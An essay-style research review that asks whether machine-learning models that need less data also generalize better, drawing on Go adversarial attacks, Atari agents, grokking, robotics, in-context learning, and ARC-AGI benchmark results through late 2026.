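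This is a clear case of more varied training tasks leading a model to use a general method instead of recall. The model did so even though the best strategy for the pretraining tasks was still to assume that each problem was one of them. But the new tasks were all linear regressions with weights of the same general kind, so the result doesn't show that variety within one family of tasks helps with a different family.

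In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that standard networks learned to handle new combinations of familiar parts, an ability called compositional generalization, simply through more data and larger models. This worked only if the training tasks covered enough of the possible combinations, a condition that more examples of the same few combinations would not meet. The researchers also proved that the number of neurons a standard network needs grows only in proportion to the number of parts, although the number of combinations grows much faster. This counts against the idea that ordinary networks cannot represent such structure.

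In reinforcement learning, the mix of easy and hard examples can be decisive. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied a task much like being given a shuffled pile of train tickets from two separate journeys and having to name the last stop of the journey that includes a given station. The model can write down intermediate stations, but training rewards only the final answer.

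They proved that if enough of the training examples start near the end of a journey, a simple transformer learns to follow one ticket at a time. This method then works from any starting point, even one much further from the end than those in training. If the share of these easy examples shrinks towards zero, even exponentially long training leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged. The proof covers a one-layer network, but experiments with Qwen-based language models on mathematical problems supported the result.

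This supports the cost view, because the model solved longer cases than any in its training data. It also shows why the amount of data is a poor measure of what a model needs. A model trained only on hard problems could fail however many of them a developer collected, while including enough easy ones would teach it a method that also solves the hard ones.

### Go programs that lose to a simple trick

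The board game Go is the hardest case for the view that needing more data only makes training more expensive. The program KataGo plays Go far better than any human. It learned mainly by playing millions of games against itself, so only computing power limits how much data it can get. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to find KataGo's weaknesses. That program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

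The attacking program won by exploiting KataGo's mistakes rather than by playing Go well. Its most effective strategy is to let KataGo build a ring of stones and slowly surround it. KataGo doesn't react to the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help, and it also worked against other leading Go programs.

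KataGo's failure involves the most basic rule of Go, capturing stones by surrounding them. A player who had fully learned this rule would apply it to rings of stones too. Such rings rarely appear when KataGo plays itself, because neither side has a reason to aim for them. Its training data was therefore enormous but had little variety in the positions an attacker would choose.

Training on the attack is the obvious remedy, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested it in two ways. One defence trained KataGo on positions from the known attack, and the other alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them. A third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variants of the ring strategy.

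The retrained programs had thus learned to resist particular attacks but not attacks in general. The deficit view predicts this, and it happened in a game with fixed rules, perfect information and unlimited practice. But an attacker searches for the worst case, which is much harsher than an ordinary distribution shift. A program could lose to every new attacker and still play superbly against everyone else. More rounds of training might eventually make the programs resistant to new attacks, since the experiments tried only a limited number.

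In these experiments, more data of the same kind improved performance on new versions of a familiar test. For drawings, new combinations and new regression tasks, performance improved when developers added examples of the missing kind, or so much variety that the model had to learn a general method. Neither approach has yet worked against an opponent who can keep searching for new weaknesses. In Go, both fell short even though the defenders knew what was missing from the training data. A developer preparing a system for an unforeseen situation doesn't know that.

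## Testing whether greater data efficiency brings better generalization

KataGo had a basic weakness despite almost unlimited practice. Researchers can also change a learner so that it needs less data and check whether it then handles unfamiliar cases better, as it should if sample efficiency and generalization are the same property.

### Two ways to get a misleading result

A learner can be efficient because its prior happens to suit one task. The mango shopper who considered only rules about stickers needed less than a tenth as many mangoes as the line learner, but the rule failed in any town without stickers. A fair test therefore needs cases the prior was not designed for.

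In-distribution gains can also be mistaken for better generalization. Suppose a new training method gets 90 percent in-distribution accuracy from 1,000 examples, while the old one gets 75 percent. If both methods lie on the straight line described earlier, accuracy on the shifted test rises from 63 to 82 percent. The old method would also reach 82 percent once it had enough data to score 90 percent in-distribution, so the new method has only reduced the amount of data needed, as the cost view would predict. Better generalization would show up as higher effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy on the shifted test when the two methods have the same in-distribution accuracy.

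*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) has both problems. The researchers gave a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra the source code of games and control tasks, and it wrote programs to play them. The programs matched or beat standard RL with far less practice, and some needed no trial and error. But the source code specifies exactly how each game works and what earns a reward, so the agent could read what an RL system has to discover. The researchers tested the programs on new random starts of the same games. They say their findings challenge the need for task-specific RL. That may be right where the code is available, but the results don't show how the programs would do if the rules changed.

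### Atari agents that learn in two hours

EfficientZero, the predecessor of EfficientZero V2, is the best-known case of a large gain in sample efficiency. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), it practised each of 26 Atari games for about two hours of real time. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100, its mean score was 194.3 and its median was 109.0. It beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games, and extremely high scores in a few games raised the mean above the median. DQN, an earlier deep RL agent, had a mean of 220 and a median of 96 after 500 times as much play.

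Like V2, EfficientZero plans with a learned model of the game. MuZero, which it builds on, trained such a model on only a few signals per move, such as the reward. EfficientZero also compares its predicted next state with its encoding of the actual next screen. That encoding contains hundreds of numbers, so the agent learns more from each move. EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several moves instead of the exact timing of each reward. In Pong, for example, it is easy to predict that a motionless player will miss the ball but hard to predict in which frame.

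None of these changes is specific to one game, so EfficientZero avoids the problem of a narrow prior. Ye and colleagues suggest that its efficiency could bring RL closer to real-world use, but they scored it on the games it had practised, so we can't tell from their results how it would handle an altered game.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on altered games, most of which they had made easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still. In a version of Pong, the opponent stops moving once it has hit the ball. Agents trained on ordinary Pong do badly at this version because they had learned the shortcut of locating the ball from the opponent's position.

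For 15 games, the researchers also tested people, who practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes before playing both versions. People did better on the altered version of 13 games, slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The deep RL agents' scores fell sharply on most of the games. Even IMPALA, which handled the changes best, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers picked alterations that had already caused trouble for most agents and that they expected people to handle well.

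Each agent had trained on 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play, over 3,700 times as much practice as the people had. On the deficit view, agents that need this much data should generalize poorly. But the researchers didn't test EfficientZero or Dreamer, another efficient agent that learns a model of its surroundings, so we can't tell from the study whether more efficient agents would do better. The code for EfficientZero and the altered games is public, so someone could test EfficientZero on them.

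The agents that Blüml and colleagues did test generalized to different degrees after the same amount of practice, so something other than the quantity of data must explain the differences. IMPALA's average score on altered games stayed above the human level. For agents that applied decision trees to a list of the objects on screen, scores fell by less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 games.

There is indirect evidence that self-supervised training, one of EfficientZero's ingredients, helps generalization. In this kind of training, an agent learns by predicting its own observations, as EfficientZero does when it compares predicted screens with actual ones. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) tested MuZero on Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. Self-supervised training generally improved MuZero's performance on levels it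 had not trained on. However, a new level is a smaller change than a new rule.

### The most direct test in language

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, compared language models at equal in-distribution accuracy across 14 datasets and three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, deciding whether a review is positive, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. They tried three ways of reducing the number of labeled examples a model needs: using a larger model, pretraining on more text, and phrasing the task as a prompt that resembles the pretraining text.

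All three changes improved sample efficiency. The table shows what happened to average accuracy on data from other sources, with in-distribution accuracy held equal.

| Change | Sentence inference | Reviews | Finding answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Better, with few examples | Better, with few examples | Not tested |
| Larger model | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| More pretraining text | Better | Better | No clear change |

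Generalization improved in five of the eight comparisons. The benefit of prompts disappeared after about 1,000 training examples for sentence inference and 130 for reviews. In one case, greater efficiency came with worse generalization. Larger models trained on single-sentence reviews were more accurate on other single sentences but not on reviews several paragraphs long, so when models were equally accurate on single sentences, the larger ones were less accurate on the long reviews.

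These results contradict the claim that efficiency and generalization are the same property, though a common cause could still affect both in some tasks. Liu and colleagues describe efficiency and generalization as "different axes of improvement". The models tested date from the BERT era and are far smaller than current ones, so newer models may show a different pattern.

A later experiment had a more favourable result, with prompts improving both data efficiency and robustness to deliberately altered text. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) reports that a model trained with prompts on 5 percent of a collection of news articles resisted such text about as well as a conventionally trained model that used the whole collection. On another dataset, the prompted models were also more robust than conventionally trained models with equal accuracy on unaltered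 text.

How well a training method does in its own domain can also be a poor guide to how far its benefits extend. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compared RL with distillation, in which a stronger model guides the student's answers token by token. RL won on the training problems in all eight settings, but distillation did better on other mathematics competitions in three of them. (This study measured savings in computing rather than data.)

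### A prior that helps with both

A theorem in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) shows how efficiency and OOD generalization can share a cause. Suppose the true rule depends on only k of n features, and the learner considers only rules that use k features. Then it is enough to have

m ≥ C × (V + k log n) / (rε) × log(1/(δrε))

training examples. C is a constant, and V measures how varied the rules are once the k features have been chosen. As before, ε is the allowed error and δ the chance of failure. The new term is r, which measures how much the training distribution and the new one overlap on the features that the learned rule and the true rule use. All the other features can change in any way.

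If three of 10,000 features matter, k log n is about 28. A learner that could combine all 10,000 in a linear rule would need data roughly in proportion to 10,000. Preferring rules with few features therefore reduces the data needed and also protects against changes in irrelevant features.

The guarantee doesn't rule out every shortcut. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a rule that identifies cows by the grass fits the data and uses very few features. A photograph of a cow on a beach has a cow but no grass. That combination of features never occurred in training, so the overlap is too small for the theorem to apply.

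### Pretraining on a fixed amount of text

For language models, the largest measured reductions in the data needed come from using more computation on the same text. When Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens, single models did best with up to 16 passes through the text and with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, set up to about 30 times higher than usual.

Their 5.17-fold saving is an estimate for unlimited computing power. The best system they trained averaged five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and needed 3.75 times less data than the usual recipe to reach the same loss. They also trained a single small model on text written by a group of eight, and it kept 83 percent of the group's improvement. A company could therefore save data without running eight models for every user.

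They measured the saving on held-out text from the same web collection, but also gave the models three tests of science questions and everyday physical reasoning. The best group of models did over 9 percent better on average than the best model trained without the stronger weight decay. They chose their methods before looking at these tests, so they can't have tuned the methods to them.

The gains are real, but the models seem to have moved along the line rather than above it. Models with lower loss on web text generally made fewer errors on the tests, and the researchers did not compare methods at equal loss. A model trained in the usual way on several times more text might have done just as well. Kim and colleagues predict that the savings will persist with larger datasets, but they base this on runs with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and GLM-5 was trained on almost 18,000 times as many.

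One explanation they cite for why averaging helps is relevant to shortcuts. When any one of several features is enough to make a prediction, a single network tends to learn only some of them, while separately trained networks learn different ones. A group of networks could then still answer correctly when one feature stops being predictive. But in Yunis's experiments on unfamiliar text, encouraging language models to learn different features brought no extra benefit.

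Lee and colleagues (2026) reduced the amount of text a model needed by first training it to predict patterns of cells on a grid, each following a different hidden rule. After 160 million tokens of this, the model learned ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one trained from scratch. Starting instead with ten times as much web text helped less. The model had apparently learned to infer a rule from a sequence and apply it, which is useful for language too. Its greater efficiency came from generalization, because the skill carried over to a very different kind of data.

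### Grokking

Repeated passes and weight decay can also determine whether a network generalizes at all. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They trained one network on half of a division table. It fitted these examples almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps but got hardly any of the other entries right until about step 100,000. By about a million steps, it got almost all of them right. The researchers called this delayed generalization "grokking".

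The number of examples a network needed depended on how it was trained. With weight decay, it needed less than half as many examples as with most of the other changes tested. Longer training could also make up for having fewer examples, but the time needed rose quickly. On one table, when the network saw between 25 and 30 percent of the entries, removing another 1 percent increased the training time needed by 40 to 50 percent.

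Varma and colleagues (2023) explained this by comparing the size of the weights that each solution requires. Memorizing takes larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a general method needs weights of the same size however many examples it covers. With enough examples, the general method needs smaller weights than memorizing does, so weight decay gradually pushes the network towards it. With too few, memorizing needs the smaller weights and the network never switches. Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined a network that had learned modular addition and found that it converted numbers into rotations around a circle. This method had formed gradually, well before accuracy on new sums jumped.

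Grokking shows that the amount of data a network seems to need can be a poor guide to its ability. The same network, trained on the same examples, can appear to have only memorized them at step 10,000 and then generalize perfectly at step 1,000,000. Someone who stopped training early would conclude that it needed far more data. But the test problems come from the same table as the training problems, so these experiments measure only in-distribution generalization. They don't show whether a network that has learned division modulo 97 can also divide modulo 101.

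### Robots and simulated control

Robotics studies in 2026 measured both how much data agents needed and how well they performed in unfamiliar conditions. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simulation with a clean view, then tested them with a changed background, lighting or camera. Of the eight existing methods, TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model much as EfficientZero does, learned fastest. It also did worst under the changed conditions, averaging 599 out of 1,000 on a set of movement tasks. The existing method that did best under those conditions learned more slowly but scored 752.

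The researchers think planning makes the problem worse, because a small error in interpreting the image grows with each predicted step. They changed TD-MPC2's training so that heavily altered images had to lead to the same predictions as lightly altered ones. Its score rose to 778, and its score on a set of simulated robot-arm tasks rose from 40 to 132, but it learned at about the same speed as before.

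This is the clearest evidence in control that data efficiency and generalization don't always go together, since the most efficient existing method generalized worst and a large improvement in generalization left efficiency almost unchanged. It is also a reason not to assume that EfficientZero would do well on altered games. However, the remedy addressed only changes in appearance, and unseen camera rotations remained difficult.

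Pretraining has improved both data efficiency and generalization on real robots. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (Fang, Liang et al., 2026) taught a two-armed robot four tasks, such as stacking bowls, with 80 real demonstrations of each. In scenes with new objects, backgrounds and lighting, the robot succeeded 8.8 percent of the time without pretraining and 62.5 percent of the time with pretraining on simulated robots and recordings of people. On the bowl task, it did as well with eight real demonstrations after pretraining as with 160 without it.

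Pretraining added 500 simulated and 500 human demonstrations of each task, so the robot needed less real-robot data but not less data overall. Success in scenes with a new background fell from 80 to 20 percent when the human recordings all had the same background, so this is another case where broader coverage helped.

A robot can also inherit useful knowledge from a model trained on general video. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FLEX-π*, started with a video generator and trained it to predict images, depth and object features along with the robot's movements. After training on half of the real demonstrations for their tasks, it did better than rival systems trained on all of them. With unfamiliar objects and clutter, its task completion fell by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 for the strongest rival. (A small drop alone proves little. Another rival barely declined because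 it had hardly worked in the first place.)

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) attributes its robot's ability to generalize to the same kind of video pretraining. The robot made some progress on ten tasks absent from its training, while systems built on vision and language models struggled. Partial progress is weaker evidence of generalization than reliable success, but new tasks are a harder test than new backgrounds.

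Yan and colleagues also report a result that supports the cost view. On simulated tasks with altered cameras, lighting, layouts and instructions, their system succeeded 88.6 percent of the time after pretraining on about 500 hours of robot data. Qwen-RobotManip, which was pretrained on 76 times as much, scored 89.0 percent, and a variant of it scored 91.4. Without that pretraining, Qwen-RobotManip scored 78.3. The two systems started from different models, so hours of robot data don't account for everything they had learned. Still, the system that used far more robot data generalized to these changes at least as well as the one that used less.

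## Measuring how fast a trained model learns something new

The efficiency experiments mostly counted the data a network used while training changed its weights. In-context learning happens after pretraining has given the model general knowledge, so it is a better test for the weakness the deficit view describes.

### How slow training can produce a fast learner

Nobody programs in-context learning into a language model. The model acquires the ability during pretraining because it helps to predict what comes next.

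Suppose someone trains a network on millions of records of coin flips. Each record comes from a different bent coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Memorizing old records doesn't help with the next one, because it comes from a new coin. A network that ignores the earlier flips in a record can do no better than give heads a 50 percent chance, which costs it 1 bit of loss per flip. A network that estimates the coin's bias from the earlier flips can lower its average loss to about 0.72 bits in a long record. Training therefore pushes the weights towards estimating the bias. After h heads in n flips, the best prediction is

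chance of heads on the next flip = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

After seven heads in eight flips, for example, the rule gives an 80 percent chance of heads on the next flip. The network may need millions of training flips to learn this rule. Afterwards, it needs only a handful of flips to make good predictions about a new coin, and no other method would do better on average. Its sample efficiency therefore depends on whether one counts the training flips or only those of the new coin.

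Text from the web is also a mixture of tasks. One page lists French words with their translations, another gives house prices, and a model that works out which kind of page it is reading will predict the rest better. An ideal predictor would use

P(next word | text so far) = sum over tasks of P(task | text so far) × P(next word | task, text so far)

The learning happens in the first factor. When a user pastes in ten labeled complaints, one way of sorting them becomes much more probable than the others, and the model uses it to label the eleventh.

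The fast learner has its own prior, which comes from the tasks it trained on. If a new coin simply alternates between heads and tails, the formula will keep predicting about 50 percent however long the record gets, because nothing in training rewarded looking for patterns in the order. Defenders of the deficit view can argue that language models have the same limitation whenever a task is truly new, and defenders of the cost view can reply that developers should train on more kinds of task. Training on more varied tasks worked for Raventós and colleagues, though only within one family of tasks.

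### Learning in context and learning in the weights

A model can acquire a fact through training, which changes its weights, or from its input. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* how poorly models can generalize from facts learned in training. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts about fictional people, such as who had composed a made-up piece of music, and gave each fact in 30 wordings. When the description came before the name in training, the model gave the correct name from the description 97 percent of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time.

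GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. Yet if the relevant sentence is in the input, models answer the reversed question easily. They can make the inference, but training on the sentence doesn't store the fact in a form that supports it. (People have milder trouble of this sort, for instance when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.)

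Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) directly compared the two ways of learning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They wrote collections of facts with nonsense words, so that pretraining could not supply the answers. They either trained a Gemini model on a collection or put it in the model's input, then asked questions that required reversing the facts or making simple deductions from them. On the facts from *The Reversal Curse*, the model answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly when the facts were in its input, and almost none after training on them.

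Learning in context did not always beat training, which sometimes generalized too when a reversed fact belonged to a larger structure of related facts. Lampinen and colleagues also improved training by having a model reason about the facts in context and write down what follows from them, then adding the results to the training data. Training then did about as well as learning in context on the reversals.

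In these experiments, the model generalized better from facts given in context, and it needed to see each one only once. The evidence is limited to short factual statements and models that are now old, but it shows that one system can learn both slowly, with narrow generalization, and quickly, with much better generalization. How well a model learns therefore depends on which way it is learning.

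### Puzzles with a few examples

The best-known tests of fast learning come from Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill and designed the tests to measure it. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker gets two attempts to find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

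Every puzzle has a different rule, and players need only the knowledge children usually have by age four, such as that objects persist and can be counted. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. People spend about 300 seconds on each of these puzzles, compared with 30 on the older kind.

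For years, larger language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose when developers trained models to reason at length before answering, and when competitors adjusted a model's weights on each puzzle's own examples, a technique called test-time training. CompressARC, a network by Liao and Gu with 76,000 weights, is an extreme version of this technique. It starts each puzzle from random weights, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, and solves 20 percent of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles. That is far below human level, but it shows that gradient descent can sometimes find a rule from about three examples if the network is strongly biased toward short descriptions.

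By the end of 2025, the test's designers no longer fully trusted high scores. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third test, describes a way to score well without adapting to each puzzle. A developer has a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them and check the solutions, then trains the model on the reasoning that worked. The developer can repeat this for millions of puzzles, until most private puzzles closely resemble one the model has trained on. This dense sampling would reduce or even remove the need to learn during the test.

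The foundation believes this happened with both tests, whether or not the developers intended it. Its main evidence is an excerpt from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI files represent colours as numbers. The prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", matching the numbers ARC-AGI uses for those colours.

The fragment shows that ARC-AGI material was in the training data. It is much weaker evidence of dense sampling, because a model could learn the colour code from the hundreds of puzzles that are public. Chollet and colleagues admit they can't say how much such training helped.

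### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games made by the foundation's own studio. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so they have to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and the later ones combine everything the player has learned so far.

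The designers tried to make experience with other games useless. They left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Two games counted as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. Of the games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are for a competition. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics.

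To see what people can do, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and it remained a candidate only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The test counts actions on first contact with a game. This is a measure of sample efficiency in which the data are moves in the new game, and neither pretraining nor time spent thinking counts. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. The score for a completed level is

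level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a cap just above the human level. If people need 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model scores 25 percent, and if it needs 100 it scores 1 percent. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports that a critic thought the squared penalty was there to produce low scores. It does lower them, but it can't explain the results at the launch in March 2026. A model that reached only the end of the first level in every five-level game, at human speed, would score 6.7 percent. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent.

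### From 0.5 percent to 100 percent

The early failures largely matched what the deficit view would predict. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recorded games by the two models, which still scored below 0.5%. The models repeatedly mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions on rules from those games. They also identified what a key did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. That level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter, but the model never recovered on the next one, which required pushing objects and matching shapes.

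In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. The ARC team, quoted in Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, found that the model almost always worked out a game's main mechanics, unlike other models, and that its failures came later, when it had to combine what it had learned into a long plan. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it on the semi-private games, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes after each move. The other harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

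| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with context management than at the highest setting without it. It could therefore work out most of the games, but losing its earlier reasoning between moves held it back in the standard harness.

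In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a series of changes to two mechanisms, and kept lists of which cell controlled what. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and for moving guards, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. GPT-5.4 had dealt with Brainfuck in a similar way.

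Other developers soon caught up. The table gives scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists tests up to November 20 but not the harness used for each score.

| Model | Date tested (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
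| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 17 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 7 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Smaller models are still far behind on the games. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, score almost the same on both sets of puzzles, but Sonnet scores 72 percent on the games and Inkling under 3. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, well above Sonnet, but only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at the puzzles is evidently a poor guide to how well a model learns by exploring. Dense sampling may have inflated the puzzle scores, which would fit these results, but exploration and long plans also require abilities the puzzles don't test.

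### The dispute over harnesses

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scores come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 percent with Sol's 7.8. It would also be fair to give both models context management. A Hacker News commenter called intenex quoted an estimate of about 30 percent for Sol under those conditions. By either comparison, the improvement within two months was very large.

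A harness can also contain human knowledge of the games. Before the launch, a team at Duke University studied a few of the public games and then built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6. It raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but the score on another game stayed at 0. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that the model could therefore read the screen and use the controls if someone else supplied the strategy. Chollet argued at the time that when a model needs an elaborate harness, the intelligence is in the harness. The Next Web reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level, and Chollet's objection applies to that result too.

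That objection is much weaker for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the company's harness changes two settings, that it doesn't target the test, and that any developer can use the same features. Keeping track of its own reasoning gives a player no information about a game's rules. Human players also remember what they were thinking one move ago, so the standard harness arguably imposed a handicap that they didn't have.

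### Whether Astra learned faster than people

In the run at maximum effort with context management, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The ARC team had expected that people would still need fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games. The team now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

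The model learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did, and moves are the measure of data that matters here. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that trained models need more experience than people to learn something new. It also conflicts with Patel's view that models need hundreds of experts for each new skill, though most of these games take a person less than ten minutes.

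The comparison with people favours the model in some ways. The foundation paid its players a bonus for each game they solved, but nothing for saving moves. Pressing a key to see what happens takes a person almost no effort, and people would probably press fewer keys if they had to pay for each press. The model can think at length before every move, though this is expensive. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human players cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

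The games are also unusually easy to learn from in one respect, because they are deterministic and pressing a key once can show what it does. If a key turned a piece left 60 percent of the time and right 40 percent of the time, or the reverse, a player would need about 65 presses to be 95 percent sure which it was. Customers, patients and markets are noisy like this, and dealing with them has no set endpoint. ARC Prize says the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format" and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

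### Whether the developers trained for the test

In February 2026, Chollet wrote that leading models did very badly on the test with a minimal harness, but that if the big labs targeted it "like they did for ARC-2, numbers will go up fast", according to posts that Hacker News users quoted in intenex's thread. He expected the test to last about a year. After Astra, he wrote that progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed would surprise a lot of people.

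He revised his view of the pace, and he had allowed for targeting from the start. So a supporter of the deficit view can accept every score and still say that OpenAI trained Astra on huge numbers of invented games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns about this kind of training. OpenAI's statement about its harness doesn't rule it out, since a company can train a model on similar games without changing the harness.

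Simple recall is unlikely because the private games have different mechanics from the public ones, and the designers compared them with one another and with existing video games. A small risk of a leak remains, since the semi-private games pass through the developers' servers during testing and OpenAI's earlier models had already played them. But a leak at one company would not explain why Google and Anthropic also passed 97 percent within about ten weeks.

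It is harder to rule out that Astra practised on thousands of other invented games. If it did, that would count against it under Chollet's definition, which takes all of a learner's relevant experience into account. It would matter less for the question of generalization. A model that has practised on many games and then masters a game with new rules in half as many moves as a person has learned something about how to explore, much as the network with the bent coins learned how to estimate a bias. But it's unclear how far that skill extends. Just as the coin network would fail on a coin that alternates between heads and tails, a model trained on grid games might fail in a setting unlike those games.

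The evidence is mixed on how broadly Astra has improved. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work on a computer, OpenAI reports a rise from 22.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 64.6 percent for Astra. But on a broad index by Artificial Analysis, the two models scored 60.9 and 61.2. If Astra were a much better learner in general, we might expect a larger difference, though such an index largely tests knowledge and skills acquired in training. The psychologist Gary Marcus was impressed that Astra builds explicit models of its surroundings, but he writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody yet knows how robust this is, and calls that "THE key question".

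The next ARC-AGI test could help show whether current models can learn a new kind of task quickly or do well only on kinds they have trained on heavily. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best models failed it almost completely, despite high scores on ARC-AGI-1. If current models also score close to zero on a new format that people find easy, they mostly learned how to play the type of game in ARC-AGI-3. If they do well on the first day, before anyone can train for the new format, dense sampling of that format can't explain their scores.

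### Learning that lasts

The deficit view is better supported when it concerns what a model retains. Astra's weights are the same after a game as before it. Without its notes and history, it would start the same game again as a beginner, while a person who came back the next day would remember how the game works. Models can learn efficiently within a context, but that does not yet produce lasting learning in the weights. When developers do train the weights on new facts, the reversal experiments suggest that what the model learns can be surprisingly narrow.

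This may hardly matter for some jobs, because the context can be very long. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, and counting each word as one token, a million tokens hold 500 hours of talk, or about three months of working days. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3 percent on a test of finding the right passage among several similar ones in texts of up to a million tokens. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the model can also keep notes after its context fills up and search what came before. An assistant with these features could remember a client's preferences for months without changing its weights.

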